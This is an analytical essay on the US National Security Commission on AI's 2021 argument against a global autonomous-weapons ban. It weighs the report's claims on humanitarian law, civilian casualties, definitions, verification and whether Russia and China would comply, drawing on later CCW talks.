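# The US National Security Commission on AI's 2021 case against a global ban on autonomous weapons

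## The commission and its case that autonomous weapons can be lawful

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what artificial intelligence would mean for American security. Its final report, published on 1 March 2021, advised the United States to oppose a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The commission argued that states could not agree on a definition or verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. Its case also depends on the claim that armed forces can use such weapons lawfully and effectively. If they could not, law-abiding states would give up nothing of value by signing a ban.

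Congress set up the commission in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, an annual defense policy law. According to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), the act asked for the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of" AI for national security, and its long list of topics included ethics and the risks of military use. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) described the effort as a drive to secure American leadership in a contest to weaponize AI.

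The commission had fifteen members. Republicans and Democrats in Congress chose six each, the Defense Department two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included four serving technology executives, according to the trade publication Inside Defense: Andrew Moore of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. The members served in a personal capacity, but the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* pointed out that many of their companies had bid for Pentagon and other government AI contracts. Those business interests are a reason to check the commission's reasoning closely, though they don't refute any of it.

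The commission began work in March 2019. Its interim report that November made no final recommendations, but its direction was clear. Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* quoted a passage in which the commissioners saw an "ethical imperative" to speed up the fielding of safe AI that would make warfare "more discriminating". A draft of January 2021, which the commission discussed in public over two days, advised against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The members then unanimously approved the final report, which did not bind the government. The report is about 750 pages long, and Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, takes up eighteen of them.

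International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Since 2014, states have discussed how these rules apply to autonomous weapons at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The talks were in difficulty when the commission reported. Russia had stayed away from a meeting in September 2020 and then insisted that the meeting had "no official status", according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). The dispute helped delay the November meeting, and states did not settle a programme for 2021 until April. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted thirty countries that wanted a ban. Human Rights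 Watch found that a majority of the convention's members favoured a new treaty of some kind.

Autonomous weapons were getting closer to real use. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel's report of 8 March 2021, which named the Kargu-2 drone among weapons that had "hunted down" retreating forces in Libya a year earlier. The panel also wrote that the forces were "remotely engaged", so it is unclear whether anyone had let the drone choose its own targets.

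### The four judgments and the scope of the refusal

In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the final text of Chapter 4, the commissioners reached four judgments:

1. Armed forces have used properly designed and tested autonomous weapons in keeping with international humanitarian law, and can go on doing so, provided a human commander or operator authorises the use.
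2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to ensure that the United States fields safe weapons of this kind and uses them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have procedures of the same rigour.
4. The commission does not support a global prohibition.

The fourth judgment, which is narrower than the headlines about it, rejects a treaty against the "development, deployment, or use" of the entire class of weapons. In January, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) said that such a treaty "is not" in the interest of US or international security, and in March the commissioners changed this to "is not currently". The extra word made the time limit more prominent by putting it in the main sentence, but it changed little else. The January draft already called a ban impractical "at present", because nobody could verify it, and both versions left room for rules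 on specific types of technology once states could check that others were keeping them.

### Distinction, proportionality and accountability

The commission defended its first judgment under three legal headings. On distinction, it argued that increasingly accurate AI target recognition could reduce the number of times that soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. Critics doubt that machines can reliably tell the two apart. An academic defence, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), replies that these critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. If the duty falls on combatants, compliance depends largely on where they send the weapon and what they send it to find. A weapon that can recognise only incoming missiles may be lawful in air defence even though it cannot identify civilians.

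Proportionality is harder, since it means weighing a military gain against probable civilian deaths. The commission left this moral reasoning to a human commander and did not suggest that software could do it. It asked that the weapon operate within the commander's judgments and directions. But those judgments can become outdated, because a commander who weighs the risk in the morning doesn't know who will be on the street by noon.

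The commission argued that the amount of human control could vary. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, it said, the weapon may complete later steps alone and people will still be responsible for the result. The number of steps depends on how uncertain the weapon's behaviour is, how great the threat is and how much time there is. In the commission's example, a system operating in a city, which changes quickly and is full of people, may need fresh authorisation more often than an equivalent system operating for a similar length of time underwater or in space. Where necessary, designers should build in points at which the weapon cannot continue until a human has reviewed its status and approved the next actions. The commission called a rule that a human must approve every step "neither realistic nor desirable", because it might push commanders towards unguided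 weapons that do more damage around the target.

That is a fair argument against a blanket rule, but it leaves open who decides how much supervision a given battlefield needs. Sara Van Goozen, a political philosopher at the University of York, concluded in Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?* that somebody has to settle this, preferably in advance. The commission assigned the task to each state's own designers and planners.

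The commission firmly maintained that a human can and should be accountable for the development, testing, use and behaviour of any autonomous weapon. In an endnote, it calls the commander "clearly accountable" when a properly designed and tested system correctly carries out the commander's intent. Van Goozen describes a harder case, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. A weapon kills a civilian by mistake, the person who deployed it isn't liable because it acted too independently, and nobody can sensibly blame the machine because it has no consciousness. The commission's response was careful design, testing and procedures for individual accountability, and it left states to devise those procedures. These measures should make such cases rarer, but they don't settle whom a court should charge when one occurs. Van Goozen thought the commission's insistence on human judgment made the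 problem somewhat less worrying.

The commission's January draft, like its final report, endorsed the Pentagon policy that human judgment "must be involved in decisions to take human life". *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), a Reuters report on the draft, said that the panel "only wants humans to make decisions on launching nuclear warheads", which could easily be read to mean that the commission would leave every other lethal decision to machines. The commission set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons, requiring a human to make the decision to use them. For other weapons, human judgment must be part of the process but may be exercised well before the moment of firing.

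### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The commission also argued on humanitarian grounds that autonomous weapons would save civilians. Its main evidence is in an endnote to the passage on distinction, where NSCAI cited a study which found that target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualty incidents for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. The commissioners added that more accurate targeting was perhaps the main way AI could make war more humane.

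The study is Larry Lewis's *Redefining Human Control*, published by the research organisation CNA (2018). Lewis's figure is for casualties, whereas the commission wrote of incidents. Misidentification here means that troops targeted civilians they believed were fighters. It does not cover bystanders killed near a genuine target. In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw figures moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four.

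Better image recognition might have helped in Kunar. It's much less clear that it would have helped in Uruzgan province in 2010, where US helicopters fired on a convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching video from a drone had correctly recognised children and told the drone's crew, but the information never reached the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack.

The figure shows that people often make this kind of mistake. It does not measure how often a machine would, and other evidence in the same study gives reason to be cautious about guessing. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air defence system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not checked the available tracking data, ordered the battery into operating mode, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis also reported that drones in Afghanistan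 had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of manned aircraft, although they carried high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. Lewis attributed this to complicated chains of command and poor sharing of information, and warned that the result was specific to that time and setting. Drones are not autonomous weapons, but people had expected their sensors to make them safer, which is close to what the commission expected of AI.

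AI is also not the only way to reduce civilian casualties. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan planned its operations more carefully and studied what normal civilian activity looked like before it attacked. It then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions.

Lewis does not oppose autonomous weapons. Lewis mainly argues that having a person pull the trigger protects civilians less than people suppose, and recommends trying autonomy first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, as they are underwater and in air defence. Lewis also asks states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, and suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the law might even oblige states to use them as a feasible precaution. The commission needed such a comparison but did not cite one.

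The evidence also falls short of the conclusion because software that helps a soldier recognise a target can reduce misidentification while the soldier still decides whether to fire. The commission wrote throughout of "AI-enabled and autonomous" weapons, which makes it easy to credit autonomous weapons with the benefits of AI-enabled ones. Work had argued in 2019 that a ban would lose both. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* reported that he thought the proposed treaty so broad that it would outlaw targeting aids for analysts, artillery crews and pilots. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that the campaign wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. Under such a treaty, most of the gain in recognition would survive, and the main loss would be speed. That loss could be serious. General John Murray, then head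 of US Army Futures Command, doubted that any human could keep up with a drone swarm, according to Defense One (2021).

At the January 2021 meeting Work made the moral case again, more carefully, saying that autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than humans and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". "Hypothesis" seems the right word. A duty to investigate is much weaker than a duty to deploy, but it is still a reason to oppose a treaty that forbids development, since nobody could then find out whether Work was right. It is much less of a reason to oppose a treaty that restricts certain uses.

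Writers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the laws of war, replied later in March in *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2021), published in Just Security. Their legal objection was that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The user does not choose a specific target, and so cannot know exactly whom the weapon will strike, or where or when, yet the law expects humans to judge each attack in its context. Weapons that learn what to target make this problem worse, because even their developers may be unable to explain their inner workings.

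The commission's partial answer was testing and closer control where civilians are present. The ICRC writers acknowledged that the commission had asked for more control in cities. They wanted strict limits, agreed between states, on the types of weapon and the situations of use, and a requirement that humans supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Lewis had already warned that traditional testing methods would be unsuited to systems that change and adapt over time.

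The ICRC writers also objected on ethical grounds. They wrote that if there was a moral imperative, it might be to exclude autonomous weapons that target humans directly, because software has no moral agency and should not "decide" who lives. Someone who holds this view would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person, so the commission's promise of greater accuracy does not answer the objection. However, the objection covers only weapons aimed at people, not systems that shoot down missiles, and the ICRC writers did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

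Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, went further, telling the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and that the course it recommended would "lead to grave violations of international law". The Swaddle's *The World Is Turning to AI Weapons to Reduce War Casualties* reports his reasoning secondhand, saying that war produces too many different situations for anyone to build a machine that has mastered law and ethics. This objection is strong against a weapon that hunts people through a town for hours but weak against one that waits underwater for a submarine, and the commission's first judgment requires only that some uses be lawful.

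Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who favours a ban, had drawn much the same distinction in a 2019 reply to Work. His chief fear was that terrorists or ruthless regimes could use cheap swarming drones for mass slaughter, and he accepted that this concern did not apply to undersea weapons or air superiority fighters. He told Breaking Defense that Work should propose treaty language that allowed the uses Work thought beneficial and prevented the weapons of mass destruction, instead of calling the campaign immoral.

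## Whether a ban could be defined and verified

The commission doubted an assumption behind Russell's suggestion, that diplomats can define the weapons they want to forbid without including ones they want to keep. It pointed out that years of UN talks had produced no agreed definition, and said it might be impossible to describe the category clearly while "not overly constraining existing U.S. military capabilities".

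Only the demand for clarity is about definitions. A treaty could describe a weapon perfectly and still cover one that the US Navy depends on. Whether to forbid that weapon would then be a policy question for the negotiators. The commission also had a definition available in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, calls this the most commonly cited definition, although none is universally accepted.

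### Three weapons near the line

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on military AI, groups it with Israel's Iron Dome as a system that a person may be able to control but can't keep up with. Phalanx meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so a ban on everything that meets it would take Phalanx off American ships. The commission was right to worry about this, but an exemption would deal with it. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours a ban. Their ban would spare systems that defend inhabited places or vehicles against projectiles, if humans supervised them and had no time to react themselves.

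Only some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait in the air before diving on a target, count as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A munition that only waits for a good moment to hit a target a person has already designated is outside the definition, as CFR's *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* explains. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, is harder to classify. It can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Whether the Altius is autonomous or semi-autonomous could therefore depend on its orders.

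The last case is a drone that homes in on its target after losing its radio link. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, and the drones could continue without a signal. This looks semi-autonomous because people chose the targets. But if the chosen aircraft has moved and the software picks the one parked beside it, the machine has selected a target. Just Security describes a similar problem with a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group" but doesn't explain how narrowly an operator must define the group, and exempting missile defence from a ban would not resolve that ambiguity.

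### The definition that states reached

States don't need to agree on a definition before negotiating, since they can do so during the talks. Events have partly supported this reply to the commission. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, sets out the wording, which describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life.

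According to a UN transcript, the chair explained at the final session how the group understood this "working characterization". A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked, such as a formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category and it chooses among the objects in that category, the weapon is autonomous. This makes the homing drone easier to classify, but the scattered tanks remain about as difficult as before.

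Because the description emphasizes capability, it could also cover the Altius even when its operators approve every attack. This partly supports the commission's fear about existing American weapons. However, the prohibitions are in separate paragraphs of the text, so a weapon can fit the description without being unlawful.

Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. A weather station sending data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon under that test, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said "operating together" meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Sensors that are not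 weapons might then count as parts of a weapon.

Many governments consider the text good enough to work with. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text, including a majority (70) of the convention's parties. The ICRC (2026) called the draft characterisation "workable and principled", and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted report a sufficient basis for talks. In November, though, states extended the drafting to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate a protocol, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The lack of a shared description no longer explains very well why states have not agreed to negotiate.

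A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which contains its definition of autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Just Security prefers to keep the existing categories and clarify them. The Pentagon has governed its weapons under the current definition since 2012, so a definition can be useful even while specialists dispute its exact scope. A treaty would need more precision, though, because rival governments have no common superior to rule on doubtful cases, as a Pentagon programme manager does, and each is likely to read an unclear clause in its own favour.

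### Why inspectors could not tell

NSCAI argued that even with a good definition, states could not check that others were complying. Autonomy lies in software, so foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to a weapon's code to learn whether it was autonomous. States would refuse, because revealing the code would endanger the security of their systems.

Two drones could have the same camera, computer and small warhead but run slightly different software. The first drone's software recognises an armoured vehicle, sends the picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves. The second drone's software attacks without waiting for approval. An inspector who took both drones apart would find no physical difference. Reading the code would reveal the missing step, but the owner of the first drone could pass an inspection and install the second drone's program the same day.

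Older arms treaties were easier to verify. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper finds no comparable test for AI. Methods for working out what a neural network is doing from its internal structure are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

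Supporters of a ban concede much of this. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) responded to the commission by name and agreed that inspectors could not confirm in advance that a drone was unable to attack autonomously. Altmann also expected armed forces to reject software inspections as too intrusive. The UN transcript provides recent evidence for this, as Türkiye stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code.

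In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann identified a weakness in the case the commission would make in 2021. Making one drone autonomous may take minutes, but building an effective autonomous force requires developing and testing the weapons extensively while they operate by themselves, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. This is probably less reassuring now than it was then, because a drone that follows its target after losing contact with its operator already uses much of the software that an autonomous one needs, and its owner can test that software openly.

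### Whether an unverifiable treaty is worth having

Rejecting a ban because it can't be verified makes sense only if a treaty without verification would leave honest members worse off than no treaty. This is plausible where a secret violation would bring a large military advantage. It can't be true of every agreement, and the commission didn't think it was, since it favoured a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches while admitting that nobody could verify it.

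Earlier treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection regime. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The commission feared this kind of cheating under a ban on autonomous weapons. Yet the United States, which had renounced biological weapons before the treaty existed, stayed in the treaty and did not take them up again in response to Soviet cheating.

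The protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted in 1995, also lacks inspections. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Gubrud and Altmann list it among the agreements that states regularly respect without compliance measures. But armies gave up little by accepting it, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and had other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

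The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger verification system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how members declare their stocks and facilities, inspectors visit and take samples, and a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a surprise inspection. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. The treaty's investigators later attributed several attacks in 2017 and 2018 to its air force, which gave other governments evidence they could act on.

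Verification helps, but whether states keep a treaty depends at least as much on how valuable the weapon is. CNAS (2022), a study of arms control by an American think tank, cites the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons are harder to regulate when they are effective enough to give dominance. The commission's demand for verification is reasonable for autonomous weapons that could defeat tanks or ships, because these would be far more tempting to states than blinding lasers. The case for that demand is weaker for a rule on weapons that target people, if such weapons would add little to what a well-equipped army can already do.

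The demand for verification also needs a realistic standard. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who asked only that a state detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Nuclear inspectors have not always found even such violations. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although all the weapon programmes involved became known or ended before they produced a nuclear weapon.

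### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

The commission hoped that technology would eventually make verification possible. It asked the Defense and Energy Departments to lead research into ways of reassuring other countries without revealing operational secrets. It suggested that weapons could produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could spot-check through challenge inspections when a state suspected a violation. Inspectors would examine what the weapon had done, so they would not need to read its code.

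Gubrud and Altmann had already worked out such a scheme. Each time an operator ordered an attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state would keep this record, but a sealed device would compute a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, so an international organisation could collect hashes without learning military secrets. If an attack looked suspicious, the organisation would request the record, compute its hash again and compare it with the one it had collected. A mismatch would show that the state had supplied a different record.

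A second device on the weapon would log the time of firing and receive the hash from the control station. If the command came before the firing and the hash had arrived, the organisation would have evidence that the weapon was in contact with that station when it fired. Altmann later added random checks and suggested waiting months before requesting records, so that the records would be useless to an enemy.

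In Gubrud and Altmann's version, the state hands over the hashes soon after the attack. This is important because a government that held both the records and the only means of authenticating them could prepare a convincing false set before the inspectors arrived. The commission did not specify who would hold either.

Mittelsteadt instead proposed limiting inspections so that states might accept them. A state would open only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force and keep the rest secret. On a drone, for example, inspectors would examine the component that releases the warhead and trace where its orders come from. If an order could come from a part they weren't allowed to see, they would have to assume that AI might have sent it. They would also keep a hash of the approved code, so that a later inspection could reveal whether the code had been updated since.

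This answers the commission's claim that inspectors would need the whole weapon's code, but Mittelsteadt acknowledges that manufacturers would probably have to redesign their systems, that openness would create cybersecurity risks and that a determined state could find ways to cheat. Looking for specialised AI chips would be less intrusive, but small drones may not need them.

Recent technical work describes tools that could help verify a ban. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes remote attestation, in which a drone exchanges signed messages with a verifier to show that it is running approved software. Researchers developed it mainly to protect a drone's owner from hackers, but a treaty has to guard against the owner, who has physical possession of the drone and ample opportunity to tamper with it. *International Security Applications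 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting verification devices on the AI chips of military drones. It warns that a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment, but says the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind.

Secure records could therefore show that a particular file had not changed since the attack, that a control station had issued a command before the weapon fired, and that someone had been at the controls, but not that this person had thought about the target. If an operator approved forty attacks an hour without looking, the records would still pass inspection. They also could not show that the drone had no autonomous mode, or reveal an attack by a drone that the state had never registered. Altmann suggests looking for outside clues, such as reactions too fast for a human or swarms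 that would require an implausible number of operators, and acknowledges that researchers still need to study methods of cheating.

The delay matters most in a war between major powers. If a state switched thousands of drones to autonomous attack on the first day, proof a year later would fail Nitze's test, because the other side might already have lost. Gubrud and Altmann likewise wrote that strategic weapons might need stronger measures than the ones they proposed, which they considered sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at military targets without strategic importance.

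## Whether Russia and China would comply, and who would bear the cost

A ban backed by secure records and spot checks would still be a bad bargain for the United States if its rivals ignored it, and the commission expected them to. Its strategic argument has four steps:

1. Russia and China have published nothing like Directive 3000.09, and their procedures are probably less careful than the American ones.
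2. Their commitments under a ban "likely would be empty ones".
3. A ban would therefore press mainly on states that obey international law, including the United States and its democratic allies.
4. Allies would disagree about joining, and if some joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that countries with poor safeguards would break their promises. How well a government tests its weapons doesn't show whether it would keep a treaty. To show that the promises would be empty, the commission needed evidence of how Russia and China treat arms agreements, and Chapter 4 contains none. The commission could easily have found some for Russia. Besides the Soviet biological weapons programme, it could have cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in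 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty forbade. China had never joined that treaty, so it had less of a record to judge.

Instead, NSCAI cited particular weapons. Russia had sent robotic ground vehicles with "limited autonomous functionalities" into combat in Syria, where they performed poorly. The best known was the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank that kept losing contact with its operators. Its deployment is good evidence that Russia will field unready weapons, but little evidence of whether it would comply with a treaty, because no treaty forbade the Uran-9 and the vehicle's problems came from its dependence on remote control.

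The Chinese example was the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone. Its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes, but an advertisement is weak evidence of what a weapon can do. The commissioners seem to have had doubts too. In its January draft, the NSCAI wrote that China had developed autonomous weapons and "is actively proliferating them to other nations", and that the Chinese government was exporting autonomous armed drones to the Middle East. In March the commission wrote only that China was exporting "armed drones with autonomous functionalities", which could describe a drone whose only autonomous function is flying itself home. It also dropped the reference to the government, although it cited the same 2019 news story both times. The commission made its claim about Russia firmer by removing the word "reportedly" from the draft's statement that Russia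 had deployed the vehicles.

Exporting such weapons was not peculiar to America's rivals either. Israel sold its radar-hunting Harpy drones to China in the 1990s.

### Refusing, cheating and complying

The commission's argument does not distinguish between a rival that refuses to join the ban, one that joins and cheats, and one that joins and complies. Only the one that cheats would be making an empty commitment. The complaint about pressure on law-abiding states also applies to a rival that refuses to join. The commission did not discuss what the United States would gain if a rival complied.

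The table below gives invented scores for the United States, assuming it complies with any treaty it joins. A score of zero represents no ban, with both sides building autonomous weapons. Only the order and rough size of the scores matter.

| What the rival does | The US joins unconditionally | The US is bound only after the rival ratifies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to join and builds the weapons | −4 | 0 |
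| Joins and secretly builds the weapons | −6 | −6 |
| Joins and complies | +3 | +3 |

It is bad for the United States to face a rival that has autonomous weapons when it has none (−4). It is worse if the United States believed the rival had none either, because it will have prepared less (−6). If both sides comply, the United States avoids the expense of a race and the danger of accidents between fast machines, but gives up weapons it expected to be good at making (+3).

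Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival refuses, a 20 per cent chance that it cheats and a 30 per cent chance that it complies. Joining unconditionally then scores −2.3 on average, much worse than no ban. Waiting for the rival to ratify raises the average to −0.3, because a state that waits is not bound if the rival refuses. The average is still slightly negative because the rival could ratify and then cheat. On these scores, a conditional ban beats no ban only if a rival that ratifies is more than two-thirds likely to comply.

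If better verification let the United States discover cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 2, the average for the conditional ban would rise to +0.5, and the ban would be worth having if more than 40 per cent of ratifying rivals complied.

The commission's argument is strong against a ban that the United States would join regardless of what its rivals do. It is much weaker against a ban that takes effect only after named rivals ratify it, an option the commission didn't consider. Such a condition would keep the United States from being the only major power under a ban, but it would also let any named rival stop the ban from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them still have not.

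### Whether refusing a ban feeds an arms race

In the table, the rival makes the same choice whatever the United States does. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots rejected that assumption when the draft appeared, telling Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races". If she is right, an American refusal to join a ban makes Russia and China more likely to build the weapons, and the commission's prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

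The commission would probably reply that the race was already under way. It wrote that the United States, Russia and China were all "aggressively pursuing" military AI, and it believed American restraint would leave the other two ahead. But it accepted reasoning like Wareham's for nuclear weapons, describing automated nuclear launch as a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which states have less incentive to build risky systems when they are confident that others are not building them.

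A machine that can start a nuclear war is dangerous to its owner, and a state may want one only because it fears a surprise attack, while an autonomous drone that sinks ships is useful even if nobody else has one. This is a reason to treat the cases differently, though the commission did not give it. Wareham's objection is therefore strongest where a state wants speed mainly because its opponent is fast. The commission shared this worry, warning that states might rush untested systems into service and leave people less time to oversee attacks. A commissioner from Microsoft raised the same danger at the January meeting.

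In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, Michael Klare criticized the commission more broadly. He compared its warnings about China to Cold War claims of a weapons "gap" with the Soviet Union, and predicted an arms race "with little end in sight". He wrote that the commissioners had ruled out the treaty by claiming that nobody could trust China and Russia to comply. His account leaves out their arguments about definition and verification, which would apply even to a trustworthy rival.

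Klare also urged Congress to ask whether AI would decide future battles. The commission could point to Ukraine, where drones are now central to the fighting. But OPB's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a story by NPR's Imogen Foulkes, says that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used there. The war is better evidence for the importance of cheap drones than for the importance of removing the operator.

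### Whether a treaty can shame states that stay outside it

Supporters of a ban argue that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, so that even states that refuse to join use it less, buy less of it and find fewer partners willing to help. If so, the −4 in the table is too pessimistic. The ICRC cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that bans can work. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but OPB notes that it gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

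This example supports the commission's case almost as much as its critics' case. The country that changed its behaviour was a democracy with a free press, active campaigners and allies inside the treaty. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid antipersonnel mines widely in Ukraine. The commission had predicted much the same for autonomous weapons, writing that a ban would not put political pressure on the states most likely to use them dangerously.

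The stigma has also weakened where states feel threatened. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty. Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin listed these European withdrawals, which were prompted by Russian threats, among the difficulties facing the talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026. The commission could fairly say that states on Russia's border did not think stigma would protect them.

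Yet the withdrawals also show that a state that complies with a treaty can still leave when the treaty becomes too dangerous. That limits the harm from a rival's refusal, provided the state can build or buy the weapons quickly after leaving. Mines are simple to make, but a reliable autonomous force takes years of development and testing, so leaving a ban on the eve of a war would help much less.

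### What Russia, China and the United States have done

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so Russia and China have had no commitment to break, and the Commission's prediction that their promises would be empty remains untested. The record does show which rules each government has been willing to discuss.

China sounds more favourable to a ban than Russia. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its ambassador Li Song told the convention's 2021 review conference that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported.

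China defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it's hard to think of one any army would want. In a 2022 paper, it proposed prohibiting weapons that have all of five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch, or the Harpy, which does not kill indiscriminately.

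A Chinese promise on these terms might be empty because China could keep it fully and give up nothing, whereas the commission's concern was that China would break it. The +3 in the table applies only if the rival gives up something useful, so a treaty with China's definition would score close to zero even with full compliance. China's proposal covers only use, so China could also go on building weapons that met all five conditions.

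Russia has opposed binding rules much more openly. It voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. China abstained in 2023. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then joined Russia in voting against in 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of a resolution in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

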